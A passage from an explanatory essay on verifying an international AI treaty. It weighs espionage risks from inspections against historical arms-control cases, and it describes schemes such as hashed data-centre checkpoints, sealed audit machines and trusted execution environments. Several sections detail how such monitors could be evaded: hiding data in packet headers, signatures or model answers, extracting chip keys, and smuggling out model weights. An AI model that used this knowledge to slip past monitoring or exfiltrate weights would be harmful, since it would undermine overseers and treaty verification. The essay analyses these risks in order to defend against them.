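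The register would help an attacker more with small sites than with large ones. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An attacker would therefore learn little from the register about where the largest data centres are, but it might be the only source for the small ones.

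Interior plans would help an attacker even if the site's location were already public. An attacker who knew which transformers and cooling pumps serve the AI chips could stop the work with a much smaller strike. The register would also describe how the chips are connected, which would show whether a data centre can train a large model or only answer customers' questions. That would help someone trying to destroy a rival's ability to build new models choose which sites to attack.

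The draft would let the body monitor the jobs and whereabouts of researchers who had worked on forbidden topics. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and mention a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. A file on these people would be very useful to anyone who wanted to recruit, threaten or kill them. If an AI body kept such a file and was accused of exposing scientists to assassins, it would find the charge much harder to answer than the IAEA does.

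### What states fear and what companies fear

A state would worry most about its military secrets and about losing its lead over a rival. Armed forces and intelligence agencies run their own data centres, which could easily exceed the draft's threshold without doing anything it forbids. The draft therefore allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. This concession is reasonable, but it would make those sites the best place to hide a forbidden project, and countries without such sites might think it unfair.

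Companies worry about competitors, since most of a leading model's value is in its weights, code and data, and a rival that obtained these would save the cost of developing them. Data centres also hold the records of customers who have nothing to do with the agreement. Krawec thinks developers would be more willing to submit inventories of their hardware if the verification body kept them confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. She thinks this would be hard to do for now because no existing body could demand the inventories.

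States could protect themselves better than companies. Under the draft, a state would have to approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection, which follows a suspicion of cheating, but the company that owns the building would have no veto. A French or British developer might have to open its training code to inspectors from the United States and China, the home countries of its strongest competitors. It would depend on its own government to object, and that government might care more about the treaty than about one company's secrets.

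Companies may also fear their own government, which could take a model for military use, learn things that help it regulate the company, or trade the company's secrets for access to a rival state's laboratories. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could bring chips together by using its power to seize private property with compensation. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Anthropic, an American AI company, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of its models. Such a company has good reason to care which officials can use a copy of its model without safeguards, because it would lose control of the model even if nothing leaked to a foreign state.

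### What companies already show to governments

Most leading American developers already let the US government test their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access to AI*. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none so that testers can see what the model can do, and a spy or criminal would also prefer those versions.

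CAISI's agreements support testing in classified settings, and officials from across the government may take part. This protects the models from outsiders but brings intelligence agencies closer to them. CAISI did not specify in its announcement whether companies hand over weights or only let testers send questions to a model on the company's own computers. Limiting testers to questions is much safer, because they cannot take the weights. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to test models while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

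A June 2026 US executive order gave the NSA a central part in testing models for hacking ability. The tests are classified, and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before they release them to selected partners. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

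The NSA's role in the AI tests is public, unlike its eavesdropping through UNSCOM, and the companies take part voluntarily. But the NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws helps with both. Foreign governments may reasonably ask whether American testers would report every flaw they find in software used abroad.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, also tests models before release. Reuters reported that Microsoft signed an agreement with it similar to the one with CAISI. The institute grew out of a taskforce whose advisory board included the director of the eavesdropping agency GCHQ. It publishes some of its results but withholds commercially sensitive material and details that could threaten national security. Companies therefore rely on its discretion and on their own choice of how much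 access to give it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a software interface or to the source code, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets, request only data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission has no foreign spy service, but it borrows staff from national governments that have them. UNSCOM's experience with seconded staff is a reason to watch who receives the files.

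In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to have independent evaluators work inside their companies, the Indian news agency ANI reported. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors. The Associated Press called it an arrangement for the firms to police themselves. An evaluator inside a company could see training methods and unreleased models daily, which few government testers can. It is not yet clear how the evaluators and auditors would protect what they see, or whether they could show it to the government.

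No leak of a company's secrets through any of these arrangements appears to have been reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because the arrangements are new and a well-run operation can stay secret for years, as the scanner operation in Iraq did. An intelligence agency can also learn a great deal about a model without a leak or a broken rule, if it takes part in the tests with the company's consent.

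## Which safeguards would have stopped such leaks, and would they work for AI?

UNMOVIC hired its own inspectors, bought most of its own equipment and accepted intelligence from governments without giving any in return. Copying these rules would help an AI verification body, but they only restrict what inspectors pass on, and an inspector who learns a secret training method can't be made to forget it. Researchers who design AI verification therefore look for ways to answer inspectors' questions without showing them the secrets.

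### Staff

By Ritter's account, inspectors on loan to the UN briefed their own governments. The UN's remedy was to employ inspectors directly. That would not settle Iran's complaint, because most of the people Iran accuses are already employed directly by the IAEA.

An AI inspection body would find it harder to employ inspectors directly. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They expect that companies would try to hire AI inspectors away, and note that the OPCW already loses experienced people because of its seven-year limit on employment.

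Higher salaries would solve part of the problem. Governments that badly wanted a treaty could pay a hundred inspectors $1 million a year each, or $100 million in total. But money would not widen the pool of candidates. Most people who have recently trained a leading model work for a few companies in the United States and China. Without them, the inspection body might not recognise a forbidden training run in a log. Hiring them would mean sending American engineers into Chinese data centres and vice versa, and some of them would later want their old jobs back.

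The inspection body could bar inspectors from working for any developer for a year or two after they leave, and pay them during that time. Many training methods would lose much of their value by then. The body could also pair inspectors from rival countries, so that one might notice if the other copied a file. Neither rule would stop an inspector from telling an intelligence officer what she remembers.

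Showing inspectors less would reduce the risk of leaks. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, ask whether states would accept checks done by software alone, or would want people to step in when the automatic results are ambiguous. Software can add up a data centre's computing, but it is less able to decide whether a model is dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors who find sarin have found a weapon, because sarin has no civilian use. A cluster of AI chips, however, can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Some experts would therefore still have to see the most sensitive results, and intelligence services would try to recruit them.

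### Equipment

The antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays show the danger of relying on one government for equipment. The Amorim panel wanted inspectors to buy and maintain their own, but buying its own equipment would not be enough to protect an AI inspection body. Few companies make advanced chips, and each answers to a government that might ask it to help with spying.

Harack and colleagues see serious obstacles to adding new inspection functions to AI chips. Manufacturers guard their designs closely, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think separate devices, for example in the network equipment that links the chips, would be easier to trust. Such devices could use older and simpler chips, which rival states could make together in one factory. The researchers think states might design and install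 the devices in as little as several months of focused work.

This is probably optimistic for a device that must withstand a hostile state. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys ways of checking that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or production, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. A saboteur could change the chemical treatment of the silicon or swap a part inside the package, and no software update would repair the damage.

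Rivals could also make a large batch of identical devices, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and install the rest. If someone has altered 100 devices in a batch of 1,000, opening 30 will reveal at least one of them about 96% of the time. If they have altered only one, opening 30 will miss it 97% of the time. Random checks are better at catching cheating than spying, because a state that trains a forbidden model needs thousands of chips, while a spy may need only one device in the right place.

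Even a device that passes every test will need servicing, and the American engineer in Gellman's account made repeated "maintenance" trips to the relays in Iraq. The owner of an AI data centre would have to escort anyone who repaired the device and block radio signals around it. The owner would also have to keep old parts on site or destroy them, because a device can store months of recordings until someone collects it.

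### Keeping the model in its owner's data centre

The IAEA says that Iran obtained its confidential documents, and UNMOVIC admitted losing papers. Inspection bodies can avoid such losses by never holding the data. An AI model could stay in its owner's data centre, with only agreed answers released, as with an information barrier.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design for the first part of such a system. It does not require the owner and the inspectors to trust the same processor. A complete scheme would work like this:

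1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through one checkpoint, and physical monitoring ensures that there is no other way out.
2. Equipment at the checkpoint cleans the traffic. Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header in which someone could hide a message, so the equipment overwrites the free parts of the header with random values. The owner and the inspectors each commit to a secret number before either reveals it, and the random value combines the two, so neither side can choose it. The equipment also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code.
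3. A processor that the inspectors trust calculates a hash of the contents. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint: any change to the data changes the hash, but the hash does not reveal the data. Only hashes go to the inspectors. A glass splitter on their cable gives the owner a copy of the signal, so the owner can check that nothing else leaves.
4. The owner stores the data behind the hashes. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data, with the model and its code, into a sealed audit machine.
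5. The machine checks that the data produce the same hash, repeats the computation, and compares the results. It then reports whether the owner declared the computation correctly and kept to the rules.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the first three steps and left the audit machine to other researchers. The machine could stand in a locked room inside the data centre, where the owner's guards and the inspectors could both watch it. Harack and colleagues instead suggest a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. That would make it harder for the owner to tamper with the tests, but it would also put the models of rival states in one building, making it a target for intelligence services.

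The inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If the owner misreports a fraction p of its computations, k random audits will catch at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1% and 3,200 audits, the probability is about 96%, however large the data centre is. The owner must not be able to predict the audits, or it could obey the rules only in the computations it expects the inspectors to check.

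The audit machine would hold the data a spy wants, so its outgoing line needs the most care. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on the theft of models, suggests that a similar machine could send out only its verdict. As a rough calculation, suppose the machine gives 3,200 verdicts a day and adds a 512-bit digital signature to each to prove it is genuine. A spy who had rigged the machine to hide stolen data in the signatures could send out about 1.6 million bits a day. At that rate, a model of 8 × 10¹² bits would take more than 13,000 years to steal.

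But two pages of text about a new training method come to about 24,000 bits, which would fit into 47 signatures. The two sides would therefore need a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, so that the machine could not hide data in its choice of signature. The machine could then leak information only by giving false verdicts, which an honest owner would notice, or by varying the timing of its verdicts, which a fixed schedule would prevent.

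Nobody has yet tested the scheme, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, and it would create two new ways for data to leak. The processor that calculates the hashes may handle customers' questions and the model's answers in unencrypted form, so the owner must make sure the processor has no other way to transmit data. The owner would also have to store all this traffic for as long as the treaty requires, creating a large archive that hackers could target.

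The other gaps would help a cheating owner rather than a spy. A hidden training run that stays inside the building might never show up at the checkpoint, so the researchers are also working on taps inside the data centre. An owner could also hide data in the model's answers, because the same question can produce slightly different answers and auditors must allow for this. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, an owner with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Inspectors worried about these gaps would ask to see more.

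### Why trusted execution environments are not enough

The audit machine's own chips could help protect it, along with locks and guards. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. The chip encrypts whatever it writes to memory with a key that never leaves the chip. It also hashes the software at start-up and signs a report of the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer put into the chip. Before sending in a model, its owner could check the signature remotely and confirm that the machine runs only the testing program both sides approved.

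Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data only inside the chip. The encryption is useless if the approved program sends the data to another computer. The model's owner would therefore want to read the inspectors' program, but the inspectors may want to keep their tests secret so that the owner cannot train the model to pass them. One option is to limit the program's output so strictly that it matters less what the program contains.

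Chip makers have improved the technology quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an April review, described the central limitation as the protection not yet working across several AI chips at once. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between chips as well as their memory. Companies such as Apple and Google use similar protection for private AI services, so they have commercial reasons to fix its faults.

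But the chip makers designed it mainly for customers who distrust the company that rents them computers, whereas a treaty would have to protect against governments. An attacker with physical access to the machine has a great advantage. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks to keep the chips fast. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attached a device to the memory connection of Intel servers and recorded the encrypted data. Where the data could take only a few values, they matched each encrypted value with the original value. Intel (2025) replied that it had never promised protection against this kind of physical attack.

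An attacker could also try to extract the chip's secret key. Anyone with the key can sign false reports, so an unprotected computer could pass for a secure one. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's verification work, warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against states with large resources.

The chip's manufacturer is another weak point. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the guarantees hold unless the manufacturer and the operator of the computer work together against the user. A company renting computers from a cloud provider can reasonably assume that they won't. A Chinese developer could not assume this if it had to send its weights to a machine with American chips, in a building that American inspectors help to run, and an American developer would worry just as much about Chinese chips. Gloria Z considers the difficulty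 of examining the hardware the biggest problem.

The machine's location determines who could exploit these weaknesses. If it is in the owner's building, the owner could attack the chip to fake a result, but the inspectors would have trouble stealing anything. Inspectors who control the building could attack the chip to copy the model. States that fear theft more than cheating should therefore want the machine in the owner's building. Trusted execution environments would be useful there as a second barrier behind the guards and the restricted line, but it would be reckless for a state to rely on them alone.

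### Feedback to two rivals

In AI, the United States and China probably have the best intelligence on each other's data centres, so the countries giving inspectors the most information would also be the main suspects. Each would want to know what the inspectors found at the other's sites and to keep the findings from its own sites private.

UNMOVIC's one-way rule would not fully prevent feedback to governments that supply tips. If the United States reported a hidden cluster in a Chinese warehouse and inspectors went there a week later, Washington would know that its tip had reached them, and the outcome would show whether its source was reliable. The IAEA gave Israel similar feedback when it reported uranium particles at Turquzabad. An AI inspection body could mix visits based on tips with random inspections and publish only the totals once or twice a year, so that governments could not easily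 tell which tips had been wrong. It could not hide that a tip was right, because it would have to name the site when it accused a state of cheating.

Scher and colleagues would instead give the two powers all the data. Hashes and random audits might let both check compliance without seeing any of it. Both governments could receive the same hashes and verdicts, choose some of the audits, and count the failures themselves. They would then need much less private feedback than the governments that sent tips to UNMOVIC.

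A body with two strong rivals on its board might also resist pressure better than UNSCOM, which could not refuse when the United States changed the terms in 1998. If Washington demanded special access, Beijing would object. But the two might still agree on terms that suit them both at the expense of others, such as a French developer whose training code both would like to read.

Neither power would stop using its own satellites and spies, and Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six ways to verify an agreement. They think its weakness is that other countries cannot easily check the evidence. Some Cold War treaties forbade the parties to interfere with each other's surveillance from outside, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty with many members should not obstruct it either. Such surveillance would help find hidden data centres, but it might not reduce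 the pressure on inspectors. The United States had satellites and spy planes over Iraq and still wanted receivers on the ground.

### Openness and security

To prove that it is keeping an agreement, a state must reveal information, and some of that information may help an enemy. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UNSCOM because he feared that inspections would expose the organisation that kept him in power. They argue that the severity of the tradeoff depends mainly on three things.

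- Sensitivity: how much harm the information could do. A separate note from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a scheme suitable for data on road traffic might be impractical for state secrets.
- Specificity: how much the inspectors learn beyond the answer to their question. If they learn nothing else, there may be no trade-off at all.
- Prior knowledge: how much other states' intelligence services have already found out. A state loses nothing by revealing what its rivals already know.

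By these standards, the number of chips in a large data centre is a modest secret, because intelligence services can often estimate it. Model weights are very sensitive and rivals don't already know them, so an inspection has to be very specific to be acceptable. Harack and colleagues believe that hashes and sealed machines can make inspections specific enough. They judge that rules about computing in data centres can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are slightly more cautious and expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

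Inspectors could also monitor chips without knowing where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine a data centre built into shipping containers and fit it with monitoring devices. The owner would then move it to a secret location, and the devices would keep reporting what the chips do but not where they are. This would answer the objection that a register of chips is a list of targets. But each device would need an outside connection, and the data centre's owner would have to trust that nobody could trace the signal.

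### Rivals at each other's gates

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other without any international body. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, in case it carried a banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah.

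Each government sent its own people, so the host had to assume that some of them were spies and could plan for it. The inspectors worked at the gate, where they checked only whether trucks carried forbidden missiles, so they did not need to see how the factory made the legal ones. A government that abused its access could also expect the other to do the same or to send its inspectors home.

UNSCOM had none of these advantages. Its inspectors went into barracks, palaces and ministries, and Iraq could not send its own inspectors to America. UNSCOM also depended on being seen as neutral, so the discovery of spies did more damage than it would have at Votkinsk, where nobody had promised neutrality.

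Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted inspection arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. States inspected each other in 95% of cases from bilateral treaties, while an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases from multilateral ones. They explain that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that it is harder for a state to dismiss a neutral organisation's findings as political. Iran has still dismissed the IAEA's findings, but the agency's Board passed its resolutions regardless.

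One proposal for AI is a new international organisation that would monitor mostly remotely, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and would inspect sites when something looked wrong. Some inspections would start automatically, because states are often unwilling to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. A drawback of relying heavily on remote monitoring is that each sensor raises the question of who built it.

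Mutual inspection would suit an agreement between the United States and China better. Each has data centres that the other wants to watch, so both could retaliate, and neither would have to pretend that the inspectors were neutral. The checkpoint in Cankaya's scheme resembles the gate at Votkinsk, except that a cable carrying the private messages of millions of customers would pass through it instead of a truck carrying one missile. Britain, France and other countries with AI developers would need an international body, because they lack the power to get equal access in return. The two powers could inspect each other while the body inspected everyone else, although the other countries would probably resent the arrangement.

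### How much leakage is tolerable?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, where they could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) tells this story as a warning to anyone designing limits on AI.

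Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks AI would make the old problem worse because each remedy leads to a new objection. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. This leaves more doubt about cheating, which opponents of the treaty at home use to demand closer inspection, and that increases the fear of spying. Better analysis does not break this cycle, since a long series of harmless reports might show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment and, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and records of power use, when the next model is due. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored reports with the AI systems of ten years from now.

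People who find inspection unacceptable can add that the United States reportedly judged its secret eavesdropping in Iraq worth the risk to arms control, and that any government with the same opportunity in a rival's AI laboratory would be much more tempted and would break its promises.

One reply is that states already live with a great deal of spying, and refusing inspections would not end it. If a rival's hackers are already trying to steal a model's weights, inspections should be judged by how much risk they add. A machine that sends out only verdicts might add very little, and the extra security a treaty required might even reduce the total risk. The Soviet Union and the United States knew their inspectors would gather some intelligence at the factory gates, and both decided the treaty was worth it.

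An example with invented numbers shows why reasonable people disagree about accepting inspections. Suppose that a rival's secret cheating would do a state 100 units of harm, and that inspections cut the chance of it from 40% to 10%. Inspections then prevent 30 units of expected harm. If the inspectors have a 50% chance of leaking something that would do the state 10 units of harm, such as the schedule of its experiments, the expected harm from leaks is 5 units and the state should accept. If they have a 50% chance of leaking its best AI model, which would do 80 units of harm, the expected harm is 40 and it should refuse. If better safeguards cut the chance of that leak to 5%, the expected harm falls to 4 and the state should accept.

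Whether a state accepts such a bargain also depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. Daley points out that if being first brings a permanent advantage, the leading country has little reason to warn others of its progress. If rivals can catch up within months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, both sides gain from avoiding surprises. Daley therefore considers a modest agreement: both countries would declare training runs above a certain size and let others monitor them, with no limit on what they may build. Such an agreement could work with much less information than a ban would need.

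Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, but says that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture". He wants inspected states to be able to check what a monitoring system collects, keeps and passes on, a property he calls filterability. He says researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works against a hostile state. He suggests that governments and companies start joint tests before they negotiate, as scientists did for the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds, which could begin as separate national exercises.
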